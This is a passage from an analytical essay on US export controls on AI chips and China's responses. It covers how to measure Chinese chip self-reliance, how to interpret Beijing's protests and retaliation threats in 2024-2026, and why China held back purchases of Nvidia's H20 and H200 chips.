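CSIS reports that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls", but that figure covers the whole year, and the general controls did not arrive until October. Pandemic lockdowns and weak demand for phones and computers are more likely to have caused most of the fall.

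A widely shared claim from September 2026 has a similar weakness. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* relies on Morgan Stanley figures that it took from Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. The bank sorted 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market, a technology market, between 2022 and 2026. Companies working on chokepoints made up fewer than one in ten new listings in 2022 and about one in five in 2026. The share contributing to self-sufficiency more broadly rose from 41 to around 60 percent.

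TechRadar says 21 of the companies that listed in 2026 were working on chokepoints. If those were a fifth of the year's listings, about 105 companies listed in 2026, nearly half the total for the whole period. Either 2026 had unusually many listings or the figure of 21 covers more than one year.

A bigger problem is that Chinese regulators influence which companies can list. In June 2026 China's securities regulator promised to support more "hard tech" listings, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). In January, MNI's *China Eyes More Tech IPOs, State Funds To Curb Volatility* had quoted a Chinese market expert who expected approvals to favour technology companies even more.

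Such a preference could produce the whole change by itself. If 100 companies apply each year, 10 of them work on chokepoints, and regulators approve half of each group, 5 of the 50 new listings will be chokepoint companies, or 10 percent. If regulators instead approve all 10 chokepoint companies and 40 of the others, the share will double to 20 percent, although the applicants are the same. The regulators may have changed their preferences because of the export controls, but then the figures would mainly be evidence of what Beijing wanted, and only weak evidence that more founders were entering the field.

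Listings also lag behind the decisions that lead to them, so a company that sold shares in 2026 may have started work on its product long before 2022. A count of listings doesn't show whether the products work or how many the companies can make, so it can't support TechRadar's suggestion that China might no longer need American hardware.

Chinese growth does not by itself prove that the export controls failed to slow China down, though critics of the controls sometimes treat it as proof. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) cites a European Commission study in which China's share of the world semiconductor market rose by 18 percent between 2017 and 2023. Without the controls, it might have risen by more. Klement also notes that China turned to suppliers in other countries as American sales fell. This change of suppliers made China less dependent on the United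 States without making it more self-reliant.

### Better comparisons

A stronger method is to compare people or companies affected by the controls with similar ones that weren't. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared Chinese and American software developers around the dates of major American policy decisions. They counted the copies, or "forks", that developers made of software projects related to large language models in order to modify them.

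Around those dates, Chinese forks rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects. American forks rose by 0.012. Because the researchers subtracted the American increase, a surge of interest in AI that affected both countries equally could not explain the difference. But something that affected mainly Chinese developers could explain it, such as the release of a popular Chinese model at about the same time. The researchers describe their result as an association and do not say that the controls caused it. They also note that both governments were encouraging open-source AI before the controls.

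*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) applies the same idea to companies on the Entity List, comparing their finances with those of unlisted companies. If research spending rose by 60 percent at listed companies and 40 percent at similar unlisted ones, the effect of being listed would be closer to 20 percentage points than to 60. But unlisted companies may also become nervous and start replacing American parts. The comparison would then miss part of what the controls did, perhaps the part that matters most to the argument about winning companies over.

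The economists Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu used large language models to sort about 3 million documents that Chinese central, provincial and city governments issued between 2000 and 2022. For each industrial policy, the models recorded details such as the industries it targeted and the tools it used. With this dataset, a researcher could check whether support for chips grew faster after the ZTE ban than support for industries that faced no foreign restrictions. The data end in 2022, so they would be of little use for studying the export controls imposed that October. They also record only what officials wrote, and a city may never pay a subsidy it announces. Zenglein and Holzmann found that local authorities tend to overstate the size of their investment funds to show Beijing that they are complying.

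### How self-reliant is China now?

Any claim that the drive is succeeding depends on how the analyst measures self-reliance. Ding argues that self-reliance is harder to measure than research spending or patents, and that analysts can shape the figures to fit very different conclusions.

China's 2006 science plan set a target of reducing spending on imported technology to 30 percent of spending on research and development. A country could meet this target without buying less technology from abroad. If it spends 60 on foreign technology and 100 on research and development, the ratio is 60 percent. Doubling the research and development budget to 200 would lower the ratio to 30 percent, even if spending on foreign technology stayed at 60.

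It can also be hard to say which companies are Chinese. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, is central to Beijing's plans, but Ding notes that an American citizen founded it, Taiwanese engineers led much of it, and Silicon Valley investors helped fund it. Local officials have some freedom to decide what counts as domestic, and those in cities with many foreign factories have reason to define it broadly.

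Estimates for the whole industry vary too. In 2023 Ding cited a forecast that China would produce 21 percent of the chips it used by 2026. CSIS's figure for 2025 is about 30 percent. China may have done better than the forecasters expected, or the two figures may measure different things.

The research company TrendForce projects that Chinese AI chips will have half of the domestic market in 2026. That share can rise without a large increase in Chinese production, because it also rises when imports fall. If a country uses 40 domestic chips and 60 foreign ones, the domestic share is 40 percent. If imports then fall to 40, the share becomes 50 percent, although domestic production hasn't changed and the country has fewer chips. Both Washington and Beijing have limited China's imports of AI chips, so these limits probably explain some of the rise.

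Huawei compares less well on total computing power. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei's 2026 AI chips will together equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in computing power. The American figure is about 6.89 million, so Huawei's output would be roughly 1 to 2 percent as large.

A country that makes its own hardware can still depend on foreign software. Ding describes a 2021 survey in which over 70 percent of people working in computer vision used PyTorch, a set of tools for building AI models that came from Facebook. Only 6.5 percent had used a Chinese alternative. This dependence is less dangerous than it looks because PyTorch is open source.

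The machines that make the chips are a more serious weakness. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) forecasts that Chinese factories will print millions of advanced chips in 2026, which Huawei will turn into AI processors. The factories will use several hundred older lithography machines, for which the Dutch company ASML is China's leading foreign supplier. The usual statistics would count all the chips as domestic. But ASML already needs a licence from the Dutch government to service many of the machines or supply spare parts, so the Dutch government could slow the chips' production.

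## What do protests and threats after new export controls reveal?

When the United States adopts a new export control, China usually protests within a day or two and sometimes threatens to retaliate. These statements are easier to test than general calls for self-reliance because they respond to a particular act and outsiders can check what China did next. On one day in November 2026, two Chinese ministries responded to the same American rule in noticeably different words.

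### The remote-access rule

*China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's best AI chips could legally rent them by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia.

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, filed a rule that it said was meant to stop people from getting around existing controls by using chips remotely (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now needs a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for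 some American-owned buyers.

Stan (2026) reports in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that the rule still lets Chinese companies rent computing power inside the United States and use foreign data centres for content recommendation. But overseas rental matters to them, and Stan cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that put such rental at nearly a third of China's advanced computing power.

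The rule came three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen. Stan describes an unwritten bargain behind their governments' trade truce, in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep supplying critical minerals. China had suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. The suspension was due to end on 27 November, and the ban would return unless Beijing extended it.

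### Two replies on the same day

On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about American chip sales by saying that China's position was consistent and suggesting that the reporter ask the relevant department (Yicai, *外交部回应美国输华芯片相关问题*, 2026). Guo was much sharper on 17 November, and the commerce ministry issued its own reply that evening. The table draws on Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) for the foreign ministry and Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) for the commerce ministry.

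| | Foreign ministry | Commerce ministry |
|---|---|---|
| **Complaint** | The US overstretches national security and abuses export controls | The same |
| **Label for the rule** | "Typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction" | Arbitrary interference in normal trade |
| **Broken agreement** | Understandings between "the two sides" | An "important consensus" between the two heads of state |
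| **Expression of anger** | None in a set phrase | "Strongly dissatisfied", "firmly opposes" |
| **Way out** | None offered | A return to consultation and cooperation |
| **Threat** | China will take "necessary measures" | China will take "countermeasures" if the US "insists on going its own way" |
| **What China will protect** | Its legitimate rights and interests | Its sovereignty, security and development interests |

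"Necessary measures" could mean almost anything, including help for the Chinese companies that lose access to chips, whereas "countermeasures" (*fanzhi cuoshi*) means action against the other side. The commerce ministry runs China's own export controls, so it had the power to carry out this threat.

The commerce ministry attached a condition, that Washington "insist on going its own way", but did not explain what would meet it. Letting the rule take effect, refusing licences under it, or adding further restrictions could each count. The foreign ministry's promise was unconditional but so vague that it would be hard to show China had broken it.

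The commerce ministry made its accusation more serious by mentioning the heads of state, because this implied that Washington had broken an agreement with Xi himself. It may also have been inviting Trump to settle the matter in person two days later. The differences don't necessarily mean that the ministries disagreed, since Guo was answering a reporter at a regular briefing, while the commerce ministry had several more hours to prepare a statement.

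### The weeks after the threat

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The dispute over chips remained unresolved.

On 24 November the commerce ministry said it would extend the suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". A separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force.

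The extension is better evidence of restraint than silence would have been, because Beijing had to act to keep its ban on mineral exports to the US suspended. The new suspension lasts two months, compared with a year for the previous one, but the shorter term isn't necessarily a warning, because the trade truce itself runs only until 10 January. Now Finance's *中國延長對美出口關鍵礦產禁令暫停期* (2026) notes that the new end date roughly matches those of other parts of the truce, including China's suspension of additional controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics.

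The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported that Beijing was holding off on retaliation while it watched how Washington enforced the rule. By early December, China had announced no countermeasure against the rule. If the ministry had threatened to retaliate once the rule took effect, China did not follow through, but if it had threatened to retaliate only against strict enforcement, the threat was still untested. This ambiguity also protects the leadership from audience costs, the domestic political damage from backing down.

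### Earlier protests and their outcomes

An analyst judging the November threat would want to know the base rate, which here means how often China acted after using the same words in earlier cases.

After the American controls of October 2022, Chinese officials accused Washington of abusing export controls and said the policy would hurt American companies too. China did not quickly retaliate on a similar scale. In December it filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization, but the complaint had little prospect of changing American policy soon.

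China's first large response involving minerals came in July 2023, when the commerce ministry announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium. The announcement came three days after the Netherlands published its own controls on chipmaking machines and just before the US treasury secretary visited Beijing. Chinese officials said the licences did not target any country. Exports of both metals stopped in August, when the requirement took effect, and resumed later that year.

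In December 2024, China followed its words with action within a day. Washington tightened its chip controls on 2 December, and China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" the same day. On 3 December the ministry banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond to the United States, and imposed stricter checks on graphite.

The sequence in autumn 2025 took slightly longer. On 29 September Washington extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. China's commerce ministry again promised "necessary measures", and on 9 October it announced sweeping rules on rare earths. From December, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. Chinese officials would have judged case by case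 any application involving the most advanced chips or AI with military uses.

Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. After he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, BIS (2025) suspended the ownership rule for a year, and China suspended the October rules and most of the December 2024 ban.

Some retaliation continued after the truce. In August 2026 China acted against six American organisations, tightened controls on drone exports and began a security review of imported printers and copiers, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). The commerce ministry said it took these steps in response to a series of American restrictions on Chinese telecoms and electronics, which Beijing had repeatedly opposed since the Busan meeting. It called its response "overall restrained" and threatened more countermeasures if Washington added restrictions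 on Chinese companies.

In December 2024 and September 2025, the commerce ministry promised only "necessary measures", and major restrictions followed within one day in the first case and ten days in the second. In November 2026 it threatened "countermeasures" and then extended a concession. Three cases are too few to establish that the vaguer phrase is more dangerous, but they are a good reason not to rank threats by how harsh they sound. A ban issued the day after a protest must already have been in preparation, so an unconditional promise may sometimes mean that Beijing has already decided. A conditional promise may mean that it still hopes to negotiate.

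### How to count threats

The best-known episodes give a misleading idea of how often protests lead to bans, because people remember the protests that did and forget the rest. A proper count would start with every new foreign restriction and record both what Beijing said and what it did.

Suppose China retaliated within two months against 20 of 100 export restrictions, and that it promised "necessary measures" in 18 of those 20 cases and in 60 of the other 80. Retaliation would then have followed 18 of the 78 promises, or 23 percent, hardly more than the 20 percent rate for all restrictions. If China had used the word "countermeasures" in 10 of the 20 cases with retaliation and in 8 of the others, retaliation would have followed 56 percent of its uses, making it a much better warning.

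The count also depends on what qualifies as retaliation. In January 2025 the commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" against an American plan to limit exports of AI chips to most countries. Three days later it said it would investigate complaints about subsidised American chips. Researchers could classify this as retaliation or as an ordinary trade case that would have gone ahead anyway. Beijing can also retaliate without announcing it, by processing export licences slowly. Stan reports that American officials had complained of slow deliveries of rare-earth magnets even during the truce, although delays can have innocent causes.

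The time limit matters too. Several of Beijing's protests between the Busan meeting and August 2026 would probably count as empty with a limit of one month, but would count as warnings that came before action with a limit of a year. A longer limit also makes it more likely that something else caused the action.

Conditional threats need separate treatment because a successful threat never has to be carried out. Suppose China makes ten such threats. Washington gives way four times and persists six times, and China retaliates in three of those six cases. China then carries out 30 percent of all its threats, but 50 percent of those that Washington defies. A researcher who used the first figure would underestimate China's willingness to act.

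### A scale of warnings from military crises

In *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), Paul Godwin, a specialist on the Chinese military, and Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, studied the warnings China gave before it used force in Korea in 1950, against India in 1962, against the Soviet Union in 1969 and against Vietnam in 1979. They also covered disputes in which China issued warnings but did not use force.

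Godwin and Miller found that as crises worsened, higher-ranking bodies took over the warnings, and China coordinated its statements with diplomatic and military preparations. In these statements, China explained why force would be justified and warned others not to mistake its restraint for weakness. An analyst could therefore estimate how close China was to acting by looking at who was speaking, which phrases they used and what the army was doing.

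Parts of this pattern also appear in trade disputes. In August 2026 the commerce ministry listed American provocations, stressed its own restraint and warned of more to come. The scale may also help explain what happened in November 2026. Both threats came from ministry spokespeople, and Xi's public remarks to Trump were warm, so Beijing was still using a fairly low level of warning.

The phrases have predicted action less reliably in trade. In May 2019, during the first Trump administration's trade war, a People's Daily commentary on rare earths told the United States, "Don't say we didn't warn you." The newspaper had used the expression before China invaded Vietnam, and many foreign journalists took it as a sign that China was about to cut off supplies, but China didn't do so that year. In December 2024, China imposed its minerals ban without first issuing a long series of warnings.

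The difference makes sense because moving an army takes weeks and is hard to hide, whereas a ministry can ban exports with a one-page notice. War is also so destructive that leaders usually want to try every warning first. Trade retaliation can be as minor as an inspection of printers, and governments can suspend it a month later. In a military crisis, China often wants to prevent an action, but by the time it protests against an export control, Washington has usually published the rule. China can then realistically aim only to soften the rule's enforcement or discourage the next one.

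Godwin and Miller's attention to preparations may therefore be more useful than a list of phrases. In a trade dispute, the preparations are mostly legal and administrative. New Chinese regulations on exports with both civilian and military uses took effect on 1 December 2024, two days before the minerals ban. Because they were in force whatever Washington did, an analyst could not have used them to predict when China would act, but could have seen that China was becoming better able to act.

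### Does a loud protest mean that a control works?

Beijing's anger at export controls is some evidence that they hurt, since a government is unlikely to put a summit at risk over something it doesn't care about. Supporters of the controls sometimes treat it as proof, but Beijing also protests against measures that can do it little harm. In October 2026 the foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching national security by banning government agencies from using DeepSeek's AI, Global Times reported. The ban could hardly have slowed Chinese AI, yet both ministries had made the same complaint about the remote-access rule.

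Suppose an analyst thinks a new control has an even chance of seriously slowing Chinese AI. If Beijing would protest with probability 0.95 when the control is effective and 0.85 when it isn't, a protest should raise the analyst's estimate only to about 53 percent. An unusually strong protest might be better evidence, but only if Beijing has no other reason to protest strongly, such as a meeting with Trump two days later.

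A government badly hurt by an export control may also prefer to say little. Beijing can gain by seeming unconcerned, because Washington has less reason to keep controls it believes are futile. A mild response is therefore weak evidence that a control has failed.

Even real harm to China would not prove that a control had achieved its purpose. The remote-access rule could make computing more expensive for Chinese companies without much delaying the development of their best models, for instance if they used the exception for American data centres. It could also cost American companies more than Washington thinks the delay is worth.

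Remarks that are awkward for the speaker's own side are more informative about harm. In the Global Times article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time". Xiang pointed to the high cost of building large groups of chips for training. A nationalist newspaper has little reason to exaggerate China's lag, although Xiang was giving his own opinion and did not attribute the gap to the November rule alone. Market evidence would be better still, such as a jump in the price Chinese companies pay to rent Nvidia chips or a delay to a model that needed them.

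### Bargaining and resolve

The timing of the November threat suggests that it was at least partly meant for bargaining. Beijing objected just before a meeting at which Trump could have offered something, and it asked for talks in the same statement. It did not withdraw the threat afterwards, and the two leaders were expected to meet again in December. A government might do all this whether it was desperate for the rented chips or only wanted concessions in return for accepting their loss.

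Retaliation is better evidence of resolve than protest is, because it also hurts the country that retaliates. When China bans exports of a mineral, its exporters lose sales and foreign buyers have a reason to develop other sources. The losses are modest for gallium and germanium, which have small markets. The rare-earth rules of October 2025 were riskier, since they affected companies around the world and led Trump to threaten a 100 percent tariff. China then suspended them as part of a deal that also suspended the American ownership rule. Beijing was evidently willing to risk a serious confrontation, but also to trade the new rules away, at least for a while.

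The retaliation also casts doubt on Beijing's stated objection to Washington's "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of a country's laws to people outside it. The foreign ministry condemned the practice in November 2026, but Beijing has been building a similar power. Its December 2024 notice threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed banned Chinese minerals to American buyers, and the rare-earth rules would have reached much further.

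It is harder to tell what Beijing wants the power for. The mineral controls closely fit the deterrent that Xi called for in April 2020, but a government seeking dominance would want them too. The deals also do not show that Beijing would bargain away self-reliance. In Busan, China agreed to sell minerals it had been withholding, but the published terms did not require it to slow its chip programme.

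## What did China's restrictions on Nvidia chips reveal?

In 2025 and again in 2026, Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China an AI chip it had previously blocked. Each time, Chinese officials reportedly held back most of the purchases. They had protested against American chip controls for years, and if those protests were a request for chips, we would expect China to have bought all it could.

However, Beijing was careful not to ask for particular chips. After Washington unblocked the H20 in July 2025, China's commerce ministry denied requesting the change, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). This denial is consistent with Beijing objecting to Washington's power to cut off its chip supply without wanting the chips themselves.

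### The H20

Nvidia developed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its controls in 2023. The chip calculates at roughly a seventh of the speed of the H200, a better chip that Washington later approved. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. In a securities filing, Nvidia (2025) said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments.

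Washington reversed the decision in July. Nvidia then ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC because Chinese demand was strong, according to a Reuters source cited by Deutsche Welle. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in an interview that the aim was to sell China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", as Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* reports.

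On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden features that let an outsider control a device or take its data. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks. The agency noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location, and said that, according to American experts, Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors.

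The summons was a mild legal step. Geopolitechs explains that a summons is not normally a penalty, and that companies can be fined only up to 500,000 yuan for related offences. In 2023 the same regulator put the American memory-chip maker Micron through a formal security review. Micron failed, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. The regulator could have opened a review of Nvidia too, but it began by asking questions.

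Officials also pressed companies privately. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that they had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *China against Nvidia's Ai chips after Lutnick's 'offensive' statements*, the Financial Times reported that regulators acted because officials found Lutnick's remarks offensive. But the remarks also gave officials useful information, because an American cabinet member had openly said that Washington wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. The timing of the officials' response therefore can't show whether they acted because they were insulted or because they were alarmed.

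Nvidia sold hardly any H20s in China after the reversal. Fortune (2025) reported that the company recorded no revenue from H20 sales there in the quarter that ended in July. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's next earnings call puts H20 sales in the following quarter at about $50 million. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Some customers may therefore have chosen Chinese chips without any pressure, though Nvidia probably would not have ordered 300,000 more H20s if it had expected so few sales.

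### State-funded data centres

*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Free Malaysia Today, reported a much broader restriction in November 2025, under which new data centres that had received any state money could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case about the others. The threshold limited waste, since a nearly finished data centre would have more foreign equipment to throw away.

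The order could affect a large part of the industry. Reuters found that AI data centres had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and that most data centres in China had received some. One private company had already suspended a project in the north-west that was going to use Nvidia chips. But the report relied on two unnamed people, who did not say which agencies had issued the order or whether it applied to the whole country.

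### The H200

After a summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to review applications individually. It required independent testing of the chips in the United States and required buyers to screen their own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* adds that China could receive no more than half as many chips as American customers bought. Washington also charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips when they passed through the United States from Taiwan.

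American officials rejected or left undecided most of the AI chip sales to China that exporters applied for. From December to May, companies applied to ship 3.4 million chips, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, including some from Nvidia's rival AMD. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these figures in November. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the figures included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

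By May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Beijing had not formally approved any imports (MLex, *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay*, 2026). In July Beijing reportedly relented a little, letting companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek apply to buy H200s if they said how many they wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

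The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the Financial Times, says that China's planning agency had to approve every purchase. Regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their approved chips in Hong Kong, outside the mainland.

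On 6 November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, and that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but had since stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

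The sales figure and the reported deliveries are roughly compatible. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips. If "several" companies means four, they received about 40,000 in total. The rest could have gone to smaller buyers or to Hong Kong, which American licensing rules cover along with the mainland.

### What Beijing admitted

Beijing has said very little in public about any of this.

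| Episode | On the record | Known only through unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| **H20, summer 2025** | The summons; the security ministry's warning; Nvidia's tiny sales | Notices telling companies to avoid the chip; anger at Lutnick |
| **Data centres, autumn 2025** | No official confirmation | The order to use only Chinese chips |
| **H200, January to July 2026** | American licensing terms and approvals; Kessler's testimony | China's application process and its possible limit of 200,000 |
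| **H200, August to November 2026** | Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales and its decision to stop shipping | Deliveries to particular companies; the planning agency's role; the Hong Kong stockpile |

There is strong evidence that few H200s reached China in the first half of 2026. Kessler had a reason to play down the shipments, because members of Congress were criticising the approvals, but Nvidia also told investors that it was not counting on Chinese data-centre revenue. The evidence that Beijing was responsible is weaker, although Reuters, Bloomberg, the Financial Times and The Information gave broadly consistent accounts of restrictions by Chinese officials over 15 months.

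Beijing set its limits through private guidance and never announced them, so it could loosen them in July 2026 without visibly backing down. The secrecy also makes it less likely that the restrictions were a show for foreigners, although officials sometimes leak such guidance on purpose.

### The computing power China gave up

The Hong Kong stockpile is the best starting point for an estimate because those chips existed and were waiting for Chinese customers. An H200 can do about 40 percent as many 8-bit calculations per second as Nvidia's newer B300. The figure is about 26 percent by the measure in American export rules, which counts the B300's speed with even shorter numbers. The 600,000 chips are therefore equivalent to roughly 160,000 to 240,000 B300s.

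According to the estimate the Hudson Institute cites, China therefore left at least as much computing power in storage as Huawei was expected to produce in all of 2026. Taking the chips would still not have brought China close to the United States, since the stockpile equals only 2 to 3.5 percent of the American figure in the same estimate.

China has delayed using this computing power and may not have lost it for good. If the chips go unused for six months and would have been useful for five years, China loses a tenth of their working life. The loss is probably greater than that, because a chip is most valuable when it is new and Chinese companies are short of alternatives.

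The companies could not easily have used the stockpile where it was. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Tom's Hardware reports that Hong Kong can't supply enough power for the chips Beijing wants kept there.

Chinese AI companies bore much of the cost. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. A company buying 1,000 servers would pay about 4 billion yuan more than a year earlier. Some of the increase may have come from growing demand for AI rather than Beijing's limits.

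Nvidia could afford the lost sales. The $2.4 billion was only about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for that quarter. In August it was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. At $30,000 each, these would be worth $15 billion, a more serious loss if nobody else wanted them. The $5.5 billion charge in 2025 resulted from Washington's ban, so it is not a cost of China's refusal.

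A sacrifice is the strongest evidence of a government's resolve when the government itself bears the loss. ByteDance pays for its own servers, but the restrictions also worked against one of the government's own goals. Xi has told officials to make AI a priority, and his government accepted slower progress at some of China's best AI companies for at least several months.

### Protecting Chinese chipmakers

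China's restrictions were roughly what we would expect if Beijing mainly wanted to protect companies such as Huawei, by keeping out foreign chips that compete with theirs and admitting those they could not yet match. Chinese chips were catching up with the H20, and Fortune (2025) suggested they might soon be better than anything Nvidia could legally sell in China. The H200 was well ahead of them for training AI models. In July 2026 officials reportedly offered to let companies buy it for training but wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference, the work of running a finished model. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still pursuing self-sufficiency.

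Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand anyway, which weakens this explanation. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 chips and domestic factories can make only 40. If the companies import 50, they will still need all 40 domestic chips and will be 10 short. Beijing could apparently have allowed in many more H200s without reducing Huawei's sales.

Protecting domestic chipmakers makes more sense if Beijing was thinking several years ahead. A large supply of H200s would have given developers less reason to start writing programs for Huawei's chips. Rationing H200s for training would weaken that incentive less than open imports would.

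Beijing's handling of a new set of orders may provide a better test of its aims. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. The orders show how much these companies still want Nvidia's products. If Beijing lets most of the cards in, protecting Chinese suppliers was probably not its overriding aim.

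### Fear of hidden access or a cut-off

A government that feared backdoors would restrict foreign chips most tightly in sensitive work and less in commercial uses such as shopping apps. The H20 notices fit this pattern, since they were strongest on government and national security work. The ban in state-funded data centres fits less well, because a project's funding doesn't show how sensitive its data are.

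The partial purchases fit poorly with this explanation. If regulators believed that Washington could shut down Nvidia's chips remotely, they took a risk by letting leading AI companies train models on them, though they may have judged that risk tolerable at 10,000 chips per company. They have published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20, but the American proposals they cited were real, and in 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced one of them, the Chip Security Act. Requiring a chip to report its location does not give anyone the power to switch it off, but a cautious government might expect one to lead to the other.

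If Beijing feared a cut-off, it should instead have bought as many H200s as it could while they were available, because chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working after a US ban on further sales. But it left 600,000 in Hong Kong. This makes sense only if Beijing worried more about companies' dependence on Nvidia than about how many chips they had. Companies that built everything around Nvidia would be in trouble when they needed replacements, and Washington had already shown in April 2025 that it could stop sales with a few days' notice. Whatever the cause, Nvidia's halt to shipments in November 2026 gave Chinese planners another reason to distrust the supply.

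### Bargaining

Beijing may have refused the chips in the hope of a better offer. Miller notes in *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas* that the H20's return looked like a straightforward win for China, yet Beijing hesitated. Washington offered the much faster H200 within five months, which gave Beijing some reason to refuse again.

However, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump for months to allow more sales, and the decision followed wider trade talks, so Trump might have allowed H200 sales anyway. Beijing also limited imports of the H200 after the United States allowed its sale. If Beijing was holding out for Nvidia's newest chips, or for an end to the controls on chipmaking machines, it did not say so publicly.

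The refusal may have had the more modest purpose of strengthening China's position in the negotiations. If China visibly needed the H200, Washington could ask for minerals or other concessions in return. Beijing made the chips less useful to American negotiators by showing that it could go without them. That would help China whether or not it ever wanted a deal on chips.

The case counts against the idea that China's talk of self-reliance was mainly a bluff to regain access. Suppose an analyst gives that idea a 50 percent chance. Suppose also that a bluffing government offered the H200 would have a 20 percent chance of keeping most of the chips out, perhaps to hold out for something better, while a government serious about self-reliance would have a 60 percent chance of doing so. The refusal should then lower the analyst's estimate to 25 percent.

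### Rationing

Chinese officials appear to have rationed the H200. They approved purchases one at a time, asked each company to justify its request, and favoured a few leading AI developers. Rationing would explain the partial purchases very well.

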